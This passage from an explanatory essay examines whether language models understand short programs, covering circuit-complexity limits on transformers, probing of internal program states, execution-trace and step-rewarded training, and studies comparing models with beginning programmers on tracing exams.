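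On more complicated programs, the same network got two of nine complete answers right, and both required only choosing between numbers in the text. When trained only on addition, it got 99% of the characters right on nine-digit numbers. Researchers continued to use these tasks to test new designs, including the one in *Universal Transformers* (2018).

### Was the claim true in 2017?

If Brooks's sentence is read literally, as a claim about every one-page program, PROUST is a plausible counterexample that was more than thirty years old when he wrote it. PROUST diagnosed 49 lines of faulty Pascal in detail that few students could match after a month. That result is hard to reconcile with his later remark that AI is not in the same galaxy as systems that can debug code.

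Understanding short programs most naturally means being able to answer questions about a page of code without being told what it is for. A beginner can at least attempt any page that uses only what the course has covered. PROUST could not begin without a prepared description of what the program was meant to do, symbolic execution could not identify a program's purpose, and the LSTM often failed at subtraction. By this standard, the machines of 2017 very probably understood short programs less well than a beginner. This isn't certain, because none of these researchers gave a class of beginners and a machine the same unfamiliar pages, and the students might have done badly. The machines lacked breadth, but on narrow questions, such as whether a short loop gives the right result for every list of three numbers, they were already well ahead of the student.

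## How a language model works out what a program does

Zaremba and Sutskever's LSTM had to give a program's output immediately after reading the text. A language model can do the same, or it can first write out the program's states and use them to find the output. The choice affects which programs it can get right, and the size of this effect can partly be worked out mathematically.

### Answering in one pass

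Nearly all of today's language models are transformers, a design introduced in *Attention Is All You Need*. A transformer represents each token as a long list of numbers and passes these lists through a series of layers. Each layer recalculates every token's list, using the previous layer's lists for that token and the tokens before it. The model uses the final layer's list for the last token to calculate the probabilities for the next token. One run through all the layers is called a forward pass. Engineers fix the number of layers, often a few dozen, when they design the model. A longer program gives each layer more tokens to process in parallel, but it doesn't add layers.

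This is no obstacle for the six-line program that finds the smallest number in a list. A model could compare every number with every other number at the same time and pick one that is no larger than any of the others. That takes the same few rounds of work for three numbers as for three hundred, and the model doesn't need to work out the successive values of `m`. A model may instead recognise a familiar loop.

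The Python program `a, b = b, a` is harder to work out in one pass. It swaps the values of two variables, which took three lines in the exam question that Venables and colleagues set.

```python
a, b, c, d, e = 1, 2, 3, 4, 5
a, b = b, a
b, d = d, b
a, e = e, a
b, c = c, b
print(b)
```

Each swap is easy, but its effect depends on where the earlier swaps put the values. At the end, the five variables hold 5, 3, 4, 1 and 2, so the program prints 3. If the second and fourth swaps change places, it prints 4. Adding up a list is easier because the order of the numbers doesn't affect the total.

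Theorists use long sequences of such swaps as their standard hard case because any other state-tracking problem of the same family can be converted into one about swapping five or more objects, as *(How) Do Language Models Track State?* (2025) explains. *The Illusion of State in State-Space Models* (2024) shows how to encode such sequences as chess moves and adds that similar conversions exist for evaluating Python code.

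### What the theory rules out

*The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2023) describes how a transformer that answers at once can solve only problems in a class called TC⁰. A circuit of fixed depth can solve these problems however long the input is. The circuit may use AND, OR, NOT and majority gates, and its width may grow at most polynomially with the length of the input. Tracking swaps among five objects is one of the hardest problems in another class, NC¹. If NC¹ contains any problem outside TC⁰, no fixed transformer can get every sequence of swaps right in one pass.

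This result assumes that the two classes differ, which is a standard conjecture that nobody has proved. It also assumes that the precision of the numbers inside the model grows no faster than the logarithm of the input's length. The limit applies to a model with a fixed number of layers when its inputs can be arbitrarily long.

The assumption about length matters a great deal for a one-page program. A reader could combine neighbouring swaps in pairs, then combine the pairs into fours, and continue until one combined step remains. Forty swaps need six rounds and a thousand need ten, so a model with a few dozen layers might well have enough for a page of swaps. *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* (2025) finds that letting the number of layers grow slightly with the input's length would probably lift the limit. Making the layers wider is far less useful, because the width would have to grow faster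 than any polynomial in that length.

The theory shows why a model that answers at once cannot handle runs of every length, and a page with a loop can make far more than forty changes. The theory does not rule out such a model succeeding on Brooks's page, but the model would have to learn a method such as combining swaps in pairs, and training is not guaranteed to produce one.

### Writing the states down and reading them back

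A model that works through the six-line program in writing might produce this:

```
start: m = 3
n = 3: 3 < 3 is false, so m = 3
n = 1: 1 < 3 is true, so m = 1
n = 2: 2 < 1 is false, so m = 1
printed: 1
```

To write the line for `n = 1`, the model has to find the next number in the list and the latest value of `m` in the line above, then compare them. The three-hundredth number would take about the same amount of work. The text now includes the value of `m` after the first pass, which a model answering at once may never compute. Any mistake also stays in the text, and the model will build the following lines on it.

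Nye and colleagues (2021), in *Show Your Work*, called this kind of written working a scratchpad. They tested it on small artificial Python programs with `while` loops, conditions and the integers 0, 1 and 2, using 400 programs for training and 200 for testing. Each program came with three random inputs between 0 and 9. The models did better on the test programs when they wrote out an execution trace, a record of the steps and states in one run, than when they gave the result directly. This was true both for models that saw only a few examples in the prompt and for models trained further on the task. The further training improved results more when the models wrote traces than when they gave the result directly.

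Written steps raise the theoretical limit because each token the model writes becomes part of its next input. A model that writes a thousand tokens passes information through its layers a thousand times in succession. Merrill and Sabharwal worked out how much this adds, and *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* later refined the result for very few written steps. In this table, *n* is the length of the input.

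| Number of written steps | What a transformer can solve |
|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC⁰ |
| About log *n* | Still only problems in TC⁰ |
| About *n* | Every task that needs a fixed number of possible states, including swaps of five objects |
| Up to *n* raised to some fixed power | Exactly the problems that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time |

For the swap program, one line per swap is enough. Merrill and Sabharwal prove the general result by showing how a transformer could imitate a Turing machine, an idealised computer, writing one token for each step of the machine. Their proof uses a slightly idealised transformer, and it shows only that suitable settings of the model's internal numbers exist, though training may not find them. According to the survey *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026), essentially all known results still place transformers without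 written steps inside TC⁰.

*Ceiling of a Task* (He, Fan and colleagues, 2026) compared the theory with trained models. It defines a task's ceiling as the best accuracy that any circuit of fixed depth can reach. If a model's written steps are replaced with filler or a copy of the question, its accuracy cannot exceed this ceiling, however it was trained. One task was to combine a sequence of rearrangements of five objects, with each rearrangement drawn from a set of 60. For long sequences, the ceiling is hardly better than guessing, which is right one time in 60.

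He and colleagues trained small transformers, most of them with four layers, on sequences of 8 to 128 rearrangements. Models that wrote down the running result after each rearrangement solved sequences of every length, but their accuracy fell to chance when the researchers erased those results. Models without written steps were accurate only on short sequences. Extra layers let them handle somewhat longer ones, as one would expect if each layer adds a round of computation.

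Erasing the written steps of larger reasoning models also reduced their accuracy on this task to the level of guessing. On two sets of mathematics problems, it lowered accuracy by 52 to 82 percentage points. The mathematics result is harder to interpret because the steps often contain the answer, so erasing them can remove the answer as well as the working.

Even when they can write out their steps, many models lose track over a long sequence of them. *Learning to Read Events for Exact State Tracking with Frozen Language Models* (2026) describes a test with five documents, each containing 1,000 room swaps. By reasoning alone, three of ten models solved all five documents and five models solved at most one, although language models usually read a single event correctly.

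### Looking for program states inside a model

When a model answers at once, it writes no trace to check, but researchers can look for one in its activations, the numbers its layers compute. Jin and Rinard (2024) did this in *Emergent Representations of Program Semantics in Language Models Trained on Programs*, using a small transformer that they trained from scratch on programs in Karel, a teaching language in which a robot moves around a grid. The programs had no loops or conditions and used five instructions: move forward, turn left, turn right, put down a marker and pick one up.

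Each of the 500,000 training texts gave five starting grids and the grids that a program turned them into, followed by the six to ten instructions of that program. The model was trained only to predict the next token. In the test, it received five new pairs of grids and had to write a program that turned the first grid in each pair into the second. It succeeded in 92.4% of 10,000 cases.

Suppose the program is `turnRight` followed by `move`, and the robot starts facing north. After the first instruction it faces east on the same square, and after the second it is one square further east. The training texts included the grid before the first instruction and after the last, but none of the states in between. Jin and Rinard wanted to know whether the model represented those states anyway.

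The researchers used probes, which are small classifiers trained to read a given fact from a model's activations. As the model wrote each instruction, the probes predicted the robot's direction, its position relative to the start, and whether an obstacle stood in front of it. The simplest probe averaged 63.2% accuracy across these three facts, and the most powerful averaged 82.3%. In the second half of training, the probes' accuracy and the share of the model's programs that were correct rose closely together.

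Another possible explanation is that the activations contain only a list of the starting grids and the instructions so far. Because the probe is given the correct states during training, it might have learned to trace the program itself, working out the robot's position from that list.

To test this, Jin and Rinard changed what the instructions mean. In one version, `turnLeft` and `turnRight` exchange meanings. In the other, all five instructions get a new one, so that `turnRight` moves the robot forward and `move` turns it left, for example. They left the model's activations as they were, recalculated the robot's states under the new meanings, and trained new probes to predict them. If the activations contained only a list of instructions, the new probes should have been about as accurate as the old ones. These are the scores for the robot's current state:

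| Probe | Original meanings | Left and right exchanged | All five changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear classifier | 63.2% | 57.3% | 53.1% |
| One-layer network | 79.1% | 76.7% | 66.7% |
| Two-layer network | 82.3% | 80.6% | 76.1% |

Every score fell, and Jin and Rinard conclude that the probes were not computing the facts entirely on their own. The size of the drops is harder to interpret. Exchanging left and right mirrors the robot's path if there are no obstacles, so a probe can get the new states from the original ones fairly easily, and the strongest probe lost only 1.7 points. Changing all five meanings caused larger drops, but it probably also made the probe's task harder, because the two marker instructions, which originally had no effect on the three facts, now turn the robot.

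The experiment is still reasonable evidence that a model can learn to represent program states without seeing them in its training text. But this model wrote very simple programs, and Brooks's student has to read programs with loops and conditions.

### How an answer forms from layer to layer

In *From Brewing into Resolution*, Chen, Guo and colleagues (2026) studied models that read Python code and answered immediately. They wrote 24,300 short programs, each with a single-digit answer, and did most of their analysis on Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, a 28-layer code model.

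The researchers tested the activations at every layer in two ways. They used a probe to check whether the right digit could be recovered from the activations. They also copied the activations at the last position into a new run of the same model that included the question but not the code, then ran the remaining layers. If the model then gave the right digit, its own layers could use the copied activations.

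In the main model, the probe could first read the right answer an average of 10.7 layers before the model could use it, a gap of more than a third of the model's depth. A successful probe therefore doesn't show that the model can use what the probe has found.

In 25.4% of programs with two arithmetic steps and 47.5% of those with four, the model reached a usable right answer and then lost it. When Chen and colleagues copied the earlier activations into a later layer, the model gave the right answer in 47.8% of such cases, averaged over all types of program. So the activations had some effect on the answer, which a probe alone could not have established.

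The model had more trouble with functions that call other functions. It reached the right answer and kept it in 61.1% of programs with a single call, but in only 2.5% of programs with three levels of calls. In about 60% of the programs with three levels, the right answer never became usable, and in nearly all the others the model reached it and then lost it. In theory, the fixed depth of a 28-layer model only rules out programs with far more than three levels of calls, so this model was limited more by what it had learned to do in one pass than by its number of layers.

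Chen and colleagues also compared loops with programs that write out the same steps one after another. Both versions do the same calculations, but the model more often reached a usable answer for the loop. For programs that changed two variables in each step, the researchers traced the difference to late layers. Copying part of those layers' output from the loop version into the written-out version closed 82.6% of the gap in how strongly the model favoured the right digit, but corrected only 13 of 70 wrong answers. Someone working through both versions by hand would go through the same states, so the model's method evidently depends more on the form of the code than tracing by hand does.

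### Whether this counts as understanding

A sceptic can accept all these measurements and still deny that the model understands the program. The page with the six-line program also contains everything needed to work out that it prints 1, but the page doesn't understand the program. The experiments that moved activations around partly answer this objection, because they show that the model uses the information in at least some cases. They won't persuade anyone who thinks understanding requires more than using information correctly.

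The philosopher John Searle defended that stronger position in 1980 with his Chinese room argument. He imagined a man in a room who knows no Chinese but answers written Chinese questions by following a rule book for manipulating the characters. People outside may think he understands Chinese, although he doesn't understand a word. Searle concluded that a computer does not understand anything merely by running a program, however good its answers are. Critics replied that the man is only part of the system and that the system as a whole might understand. Searle answered that the man could memorise the rule book and still not understand Chinese.

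Philosophers still disagree about this, but we can compare AI systems with a beginning student without settling the question. If Searle is right, no test result could show that a machine understands a program, even if the machine outperformed every professional programmer. Brooks did not require a human-like process.

Jin and Rinard cite a 2020 paper by Emily Bender and Alexander Koller for the view that a model trained only on the form of language reproduces surface patterns and has no access to meaning. Bender and Koller allowed that a system could learn meaning from programs paired with tests of what they do, but they thought a human developer would first have to give the system the ability to recognise and interpret such tests. Jin and Rinard reply that they gave their model no such ability. It learned from pairs of grids by predicting the next token, and their probes still found aspects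 of the programs' meaning.

Programs are unusually well suited to learning meaning from text. The statement `m = n` refers to the value of a variable, which a text can contain, while a text about coffee refers to something outside the text. Bender and Koller's objection is therefore weaker for predicting a program's output than for explaining its purpose. For example, explaining why a program for the Rainfall Problem rejects negative amounts requires knowing something about rain.

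### Training on execution traces

Programmers mostly publish code without a record of what happens when it runs, so a model trained on ordinary code sees relatively few program states. Meta's FAIR CodeGen Team tried to supply more of them when training the Code World Model, released in September 2025 (*CWM*, 2025). The model has 32 billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts). *Debugging code world models* (2026) explains that a world model predicts the next state of something from its current state and an action. Here the action is a line of Python, and the state is mainly the values of the local variables.

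Meta's team ran more than 120 million Python functions and recorded the variables after each line. A trace for the six-line program would alternate lines of code with the variables' values, using dots in place of any value that had not changed. The team also had another language model rewrite 75 million traces as explanations in ordinary English.

The effect of the traces was measured on smaller models with 8 billion parameters, which had the same initial training and differed only in the material added in the last part of training. In the CRUXEval benchmark, a model predicts an output or an input of a short Python function. In SWE-bench Verified, a model has to fix reported faults in real software projects.

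| Material added | CRUXEval, output | CRUXEval, input | SWE-bench Verified |
|---|---|---|---|
| None of the three | 45.4% | 44.1% | 14.6% |
| Records of code changes on GitHub | 44.6% | 45.8% | 18.6% |
| The same, with execution traces | 73.9% | 51.5% | 18.4% |
| The same, with recorded attempts at software tasks | 74.5% | 54.8% | 22.1% |

The traces raised scores on output prediction by 29.3 percentage points. They raised scores on input prediction by much less, perhaps because a trace follows a program forwards, while predicting an input requires reasoning backwards from the result. On SWE-bench Verified, they changed the score by only 0.2 points, or one problem out of 500.

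This is evidence against the idea that a model that follows short programs better will also be better at repairing large ones. However, it comes from one experiment with small models, and the traces gave output prediction an advantage because they are close to direct practice for it. A model working on a software project can also run the code, so it has less need to predict the result. The attempts at software tasks, which resemble SWE-bench much more closely, did improve the SWE-bench score.

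The finished model gave the right output for 87.7% of the CRUXEval functions when it wrote a complete trace and read the result from it. When it reasoned freely in words instead, it got 94.3% right but used more than twice as many tokens. A strict line-by-line trace is apparently not always the best way for a model to work out an output.

Meta's team also tested the model on Turing's question of whether a program will ever stop. They used 230 small programs, half of which run forever on some input. Traces are of limited use here because a recorded run always ends. The Code World Model got 37% right when it answered without reasoning, less than the 50% it would have scored by always predicting that the program stops. With reasoning, it got 94%. Qwen3-32B, a model of the same size that Meta had not trained on its traces, also got 94%. The team had expected the task to be hard, and they warn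 that these programs are much simpler than real software.

### Rewarding correct steps

Other researchers use reinforcement learning, in which a model makes many attempts, software scores them, and training makes the model more likely to produce attempts like those that scored well. If the software scores only the final output, an attempt that reaches the right answer by luck, through wrong steps, gets full marks. In 2026, two groups tried to prevent this by checking the steps as well.

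Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *StepCodeReasoner*, had a language model add `print` statements at important points in each program. They trained a model to predict what each statement would print. A Python interpreter supplied the correct values, and each correct prediction earned a reward, which was larger if the later predictions were also correct.

Wang and colleagues put no `print` statements inside loops, to keep the traces short. In the six-line program, their method would check that `m` starts at 3 and is 1 after the loop, but not its value at the end of the first pass. They say their method effectively rules out right answers from flawed reasoning, but a model could still make a mistake inside a loop and reach the right value by luck before the next check.

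Qin, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing the Code Reasoning Capabilities of LLMs via Consistency-based Reinforcement Learning*, are stricter about early mistakes. Their system, CodeThinker, divides a program into blocks and compares the model's state after each block with the true one. Let δ be 1 for a block whose state is right and 0 for one whose state is wrong. The credit for block *t* is then

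*w*ₜ × δ₁ × δ₂ × … × δₜ,

where *w*ₜ is larger for blocks with more complicated logic. A single wrong state makes this product zero for that block and all the later ones. The final answer earns its own reward only if every state before it was right.

CodeThinker treats a whole loop as one block, so it doesn't check individual passes either. One of its examples adds up the whole numbers below 1,000 and then doubles the sum. The trace contains 499,500 after the loop and 999,000 after the doubling. A model can get the first value from the formula for such a sum, as many people would, without writing out a thousand additions.

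Both groups report gains for models with 7 billion parameters. StepCodeReasoner scored 91.1% on CRUXEval, compared with 86.0% for CodeReasoner, an earlier system whose training rewarded only final answers. CodeThinker averaged 82.57% on three sets of output-prediction questions, compared with 79.20% for CodeReasoner. The two papers' results are not directly comparable. Qin and colleagues retrained CodeReasoner under their own conditions and measured only 73.45% on CRUXEval's output questions, so differences in set-up can affect scores more than the improvements either group reports.

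The benefits extended somewhat beyond predicting outputs. Wang and colleagues' model also got better at writing solutions to programming puzzles. CodeThinker gained 5.33 percentage points in mathematics and 3.11 points on code in 17 other programming languages, with no extra training for either. These are all short, self-contained problems, so the gains don't contradict Meta's finding that traces made no difference to repairing whole software projects.

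## Language models on tests written for beginners

Teachers have collected many questions that identify students who can't yet follow a short program. Researchers began testing language models on such questions in 2022, and scores have risen so quickly since then that a result from two years ago is a poor guide to current models.

### From Codex to GPT-4

The early tests mostly asked models to write code. In 2022, James Finnie-Ansley and colleagues found that Codex, an OpenAI model for programming, outperformed most students on exercises from a first course. In 2023, Jaromir Savelka and colleagues gave an early GPT model multiple-choice questions from Python courses, and it scored at least 49% on those from the first course. *Let's Ask AI About Their Programs* (Lehtinen, Koutcheme and Hellas, 2024) describes both results and then tests whether a model can answer questions about code it is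 given, which is closer to Brooks's claim.

They had GPT-3.5 write ten different programs for each of six beginners' exercises, such as averaging the positive numbers in a list. Software then generated 399 multiple-choice questions about the 60 programs. These are the scores for six of the eight types of question:

| Question about the program | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Which of these are variable names? | 73% | 98% |
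| On which line does the program create this variable? | 63% | 93% |
| Which is the last line inside this loop? | 40% | 72% |
| What role does this variable play? | 83% | 91% |
| How many times does this loop run? | 68% | 86% |
| Which values does this variable take, in order? | 55% | 70% |
| All eight types | 69% | 88% |

In other studies, students correctly answered 30% to 50% of similar tracing questions about their own programs, and more than 70% of questions about names and line numbers. Both models traced better than the average student, but GPT-3.5 was worse at finding lines. The comparison is rough because the students were asked about different programs, sometimes in a different programming language.

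Lehtinen and colleagues sorted the wrong answers into ten types by the first error in each. Teachers would recognize some of GPT-4's mistakes. In ten answers it described steps that the program would not carry out, and in six it misread the question. Other mistakes were stranger. It miscounted lines 13 times, and 14 times it gave a wrong answer and then made up a justification. Asked where one loop ended, it chose line 6, explained that lines 6 and 7 were both inside the loop, and concluded that line 6 was the last. The prompt said to answer and explain, and GPT-4 nearly always answered first, so its explanation could not help it find the answer.

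### Thirty misconceptions and sixty questions

By October 2026, the leading models made almost no mistakes on questions written for beginners. Yeltekin and Bauer (2026), in *Can LLMs Simulate Novice Programmers' Misconceptions?*, took 30 misconceptions about Python from ProgMiscon, an online catalogue of false beliefs that researchers have found in students. For each one, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 wrote a four-option multiple-choice question and a true-or-false question. Yeltekin and Bauer checked all 60 questions and revised four that did not fit the misconception well enough.

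Every question had a wrong answer that a student with the misconception would be expected to choose. One question closely resembles the earlier example about `and`. Its program checks whether a list has any items and whether the first one is 1, and prints "safe" if either condition is false. The list is empty, so the right answer is "safe". A student who thinks that Python always evaluates both conditions would choose the option that predicts an error.

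Thirteen models answered all 60 questions as multiple choice. They also answered 27 of them without the options, predicting the output and briefly explaining it. The other 33 could not be asked without the options, which contained part of the problem.

| Model | With options (of 60) | Without options (of 27) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 60 | 27 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 60 | 26 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 60 | 26 |
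| GPT-5.6 Sol | 60 | 25 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 60 | 26 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 60 | 27 |
| Qwen3 30B | 60 | 25 |
| Qwen3-Coder 30B | 58 | 24 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 57 | 22 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 14B | 58 | 24 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 57 | 26 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 50 | 17 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 7B | 50 | 20 |

The numbers ending in B are billions of parameters. Random guessing would score 22 or 23 out of 60 on average, and even the weakest models did well above that. Yeltekin and Bauer conclude that models with 14 billion parameters or fewer struggle to follow a running program. OLMo 3 doesn't fit that conclusion, because it is as small as the two weakest models but did as well as Claude Sonnet 5 without answer options. The Qwen2.5 models date from 2024 and OLMo 3 from 2025, so differences in training may matter as much as size.

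### Imitating a misconception and diagnosing one

In another test, the researchers described a misconception and asked each model to answer as a student who held it would. The six Anthropic and OpenAI models chose the expected wrong answer on 85% to 97% of the questions. These scores are less impressive than they look because half of the questions offer only "true" and "false", and a model can find the expected wrong answer to those by working out the right answer and choosing the other.

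Some models trained specially for programming kept giving the correct answer instead. Yeltekin and Bauer think that these models have seen so much correct code that a description of a false belief in the prompt can't overcome the habit. In its written reasoning, Qwen3-Coder started out assuming the misconception, broke off partway and simply solved the problem. The scores support this explanation only for the largest pair of models:

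| Size | Coding model chose the expected wrong answer | General model of the same size did so |
|---|---|---|
| 30B | 45% | 87% |
| 14B | 55% | 62% |
| 7B | 53% | 38% |

The gap at 14B is four questions, and at 7B the coding model imitated better than the general one. If training on correct code were the whole explanation, the smallest coding model should have reverted to the correct answer more often than its general counterpart, but it did so much less often.

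Keramati, Cao and Mohammadi (2026), in *Simulating Students' Java Programming Errors with Large Language Models*, asked models to make the logical errors that students make in Java. In a blinded comparison, experts could not tell the models' errors from real students' errors. But the models differed in how closely their errors matched what students had submitted, and on the problems that students struggled with most, the models' errors were more varied and less like the students' own.

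In the last tests, each model was given a question and the mistaken student's answer, and had to identify what the student wrongly believed. The six leading models were right 85% to 92% of the time when they answered in their own words, and 92% to 98% of the time when they chose from all 30 misconceptions, where a guess would be right about 3% of the time. They did better on true-or-false questions, which targeted one misconception more narrowly, than on questions with four options, where a single wrong choice can be harder to trace to its cause.

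Diagnosis is a teacher's job, and Brooks asked only for a student's level of understanding. PROUST did roughly the same thing in the 1980s, but its developers had to supply the goals and likely bugs for each exercise, which these models did not need. However, the models' task was easier in one respect, because each question was built around one misconception, while PROUST had to untangle several bugs in a whole program.

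### How much sixty right answers can show

Sixty out of sixty is a perfect score on a small test. Suppose a model would get a fraction *p* of all such questions wrong. The chance that it answers 60 in a row correctly is (1 − *p*)⁶⁰. This falls to 5% when

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/60) ≈ 0.049.

A perfect score therefore rules out, with 95% confidence, an error rate above about 5%. For a perfect score on 27 questions, that limit is about 10%. GPT-5.6 Sol made two mistakes in 27 questions, which is compatible with an error rate of more than 20%.

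These limits assume that the questions are independent, but the 60 questions come in pairs. A model that knows the rule behind one question in a pair will probably get the other right too. If each pair counted as a single question, the limit for a perfect score would be about 10%. The calculation also applies only to questions like these, not to longer programs.

An uncertainty of 5 or 10 percentage points matters less here than it would to somebody relying on a model's answers, because beginning students have often scored 60% or less on tracing questions. The bigger problem is that no students took this test, so Yeltekin and Bauer have no student scores to support their statement that the smaller models seem unable to follow execution "at the same level as students". ProgMiscon shows that students have these misconceptions, but comparing students with the models would require knowing how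 many a typical beginner has. A student who had six of the 30 misconceptions and made no other mistakes would score 48, just below the weakest models.

A Claude model also wrote the questions and helped grade the open answers, and people reviewed both. Any advantage this gave Anthropic's models is hard to see in the scores, since three OpenAI models and Qwen3 30B also got all 60 right. But language models may tend to write questions that are easy for other language models.

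It is also unclear whether the leading models answered from the text alone. Yeltekin and Bauer accessed them through programming interfaces or command-line tools, and command-line tools can often run code. They do not mention turning this feature off. The models' mistakes on the open questions suggest that they weren't routinely running the programs, because a model that did so would rarely get the output wrong.

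### Students and chatbots on the same exam

A real exam avoids some of these problems, because teachers write it and students take it. In *Revisiting the Performance of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Introductory Object-Oriented Programming Assessments*, Lepp and Kaimre (2026) gave five chatbots the tests and exam from a first-year Java course at the University of Tartu. The students had already completed a Python course, so they knew much more programming than Brooks's student. The chatbots received the questions in Estonian, as the students had, and only their first reply counted.

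The exam lasted an hour. Students could consult their notes and search the web but were not allowed to run code or use AI. On some questions they had to work out what a few lines of Java would print, and on others which word would complete a program. Each student received one random question per topic from a pool. The chatbots answered ten questions from each pool, and Lepp and Kaimre averaged the results. They had tested ChatGPT and Copilot on the same questions a year earlier.

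| | Exam score in 2025 (of 33) | Exam score in 2026 (of 33) |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 23.8 | 31.0 |
| Claude | not tested | 31.0 |
| Gemini | not tested | 30.7 |
| DeepSeek | not tested | 29.5 |
| Copilot | 27.1 | 29.5 |

Students from earlier years averaged 26.9. All five chatbots beat that average in 2026, but a year earlier ChatGPT had scored in the bottom quarter. Most of the chatbots were free versions, and ChatGPT and Claude used older models than the ones Yeltekin and Bauer tested.

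Lepp and Kaimre point out that none of the chatbots reached the top tenth of the class. The comparison is slightly unfair to the chatbots. Their scores were averaged over ten questions per topic, which evens out good and bad luck, while some students probably reached the top tenth because they drew questions that suited them.

The chatbots made no mistakes on the basics of objects and classes. In 2025, ChatGPT and Copilot got every question about stacks wrong (a stack is a list in which the last item added is the first to come out), but in 2026 the chatbots made only one mistake on data structures, when Gemini listed items in the wrong order. They lost marks mainly on more advanced topics, especially interfaces, which in Java list the methods a class must provide. All five chatbots wrongly stated that an interface can't contain constants. They did worst at matching code to pictures of what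 it would draw, the only questions on which any of them scored zero.

DeepSeek wrongly claimed that the Estonian word "pakend" does not contain "aken". It is hard to imagine a student making this mistake, since anyone can check the claim by looking at the letters. DeepSeek may have made it because language models receive text as tokens rather than letters.

The course also had two tests in which students wrote whole programs. Most chatbots scored at least 15 of the 16 points on every version, compared with student averages of 14.6 and 13.4. Copilot and Claude each scored zero once, because of a misplaced quotation mark and a missing import line. Students could compile and test their programs before handing them in, so they had a chance to catch such errors.

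*Do Machines Struggle Where Humans Do?* (Le, Nguyen and Nguyen, 2026) compares people and models only on output prediction. It reuses a study in which 50 computer science undergraduates read Python or JavaScript functions of fewer than 15 lines and predicted the exact output for a given input. On the original code, the undergraduates were right 40% of the time, and the least experienced group was right 34% of the time. Seven small models that anyone can download answered the same items. DeepSeek's 7-billion-parameter reasoning model was right 64% of the time, and the 3-billion-parameter SmolLM3 was right 45% of the time. The other five scored between 5% and 16%.

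The models' scores combine 21 ways of asking the question, some of them meant to make it harder, for example by limiting the answer to 50 tokens or adding distracting code. The models would probably have scored higher if the researchers had simply asked them to work through the function. Even so, the better of these small reasoning models, which was far from the best model available in 2026, beat the undergraduates by more than 20 percentage points.

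### What an exam built for people measures

Brooks would not accept these scores at face value. He argued in 2018 that exams are designed to measure people, and he added a comparison with a stop sign that has a few pieces of tape on it. People still see a stop sign, but a vision system for self-driving cars classified it as a 45 mph speed limit sign. In his view, researchers who announce that a system can read or understand because it passed a human test are relying on an invalid measure.

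Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025) formalize much the same objection in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*. People tend to misunderstand a concept in a limited number of ways, so a small set of well-chosen questions, which the researchers call a keystone, can rule out every mistaken interpretation that people have. A keystone also works for language models if they misunderstand the concept only in ways that people do. If models can misunderstand it in other ways, they may answer every keystone question correctly and still have the concept wrong.

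The question about `and` shows how this could happen. Suppose every student believes either that Python skips the right side of `and` when the left is false, or that it always evaluates both sides. Given an empty list, students with the first belief would answer "safe", and students with the second would expect an error. A model might hold neither belief and have learned only that programs usually end without an error if they check a list's length before using its first item. It would also answer "safe", so the question would not distinguish it from a student who knows the rule.

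Mancoridis and colleagues looked for cases in literature, game theory and psychology where a model could define a concept but not use it. They tested seven models on 32 concepts. The models gave correct definitions 94% of the time, but when they had defined a concept correctly, they still failed about 40% of the tasks that involved producing or editing an example of it. For instance, GPT-4o correctly explained an ABAB rhyme scheme, wrote lines that did not rhyme, and then recognised that they did not. The study did not cover programming, and its models are older than those that scored 60 out of 60.

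Human exams are also sometimes weaker evidence of understanding than the argument implies. Lehtinen and colleagues cite earlier research in which students wrote working programs and then failed simple questions about them, so a working program didn't prove that those students understood it either.

The scores are still meaningful despite the objection. Mancoridis and colleagues accept that a model that scores 95% on a random sample of exam questions should score about 95% on another similar sample. So a model can be better than beginners at answering beginners' questions, even if the exam is a poor guide to what else the model can do.

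### Whether models and students make the same mistakes

The strength of the objection depends partly on whether models and people make the same mistakes. Lepp and Kaimre say that several of the chatbots' errors closely resemble known misconceptions, but they did not compare these errors with the students' answers question by question.

*Do LLMs Make Mistakes Like Students?* (Liu, Sonkar and Baraniuk, 2025) compared language models' wrong answers with students' on 3,202 multiple-choice questions. The questions covered school and university subjects, but not computing. When a model answered wrongly, it chose the students' most common wrong answer 49% to 59% of the time. Choosing at random among the three wrong options would match that answer a third of the time. The study found a moderate alignment between models' errors and students', although Yeltekin and Bauer cite it as showing that the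 two do not align.

Results are also mixed on whether models have trouble with the same questions as people. Le and colleagues found that reasoning models tended to fail on code that people found hard, but other models showed almost no such pattern. *How do Humans and LLMs Process Confusing Code?* (2025) also reports a link between code that confuses programmers and code that models predict poorly, although its participants were intermediate programmers, not beginners. *Do LLMs Give Psychometrically Plausible Responses in Educational Assessments?*, a 2025 study of school tests, reports a moderate link between human and model difficulty on some reading questions. On other parts of the tests, however, some models gave the right answer a higher probability when the question was harder for people.

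Models and students therefore share some misunderstandings but not others. GPT-4's trouble with line numbers and DeepSeek's trouble with the letters of a word show that a beginners' exam can miss weaknesses that only models have. Most of this evidence comes from weaker models, because a model that answers everything correctly leaves no errors to compare. A model with a perfect score might have no misunderstandings in the area, or only ones the exam doesn't test.

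### Questions a model may have seen before

If a model's training data contained the test questions or close copies, a problem called contamination, a high score may show only that the model memorized them. Outsiders usually can't check for this because they don't know exactly what a model was trained on. The functions that Le and colleagues took from the earlier human study came from a public benchmark. For a second set of questions, they tried to limit contamination by using a cutoff date of May 2025, but they warn that a model's release date is only a rough guide to what its training data contained.

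The Estonian exam has a related weakness, because its questions were entered into ChatGPT and Copilot in 2025 and companies may train new models on such conversations. This probably doesn't explain much of ChatGPT's improvement, since Claude and Gemini weren't part of the 2025 test and scored about as high in 2026. But students could have pasted questions from the course into any of these chatbots.

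Yeltekin and Bauer wrote new questions, which prevents a model from reciting an answer it has seen word for word but does not make the material unfamiliar. ProgMiscon is public, and checking that a list isn't empty before using its first item is one of the most common habits in programming. A model could get the new question right because it has seen thousands of similar lines. A student who has done many practice exercises could also rely on familiarity, though from far fewer examples.

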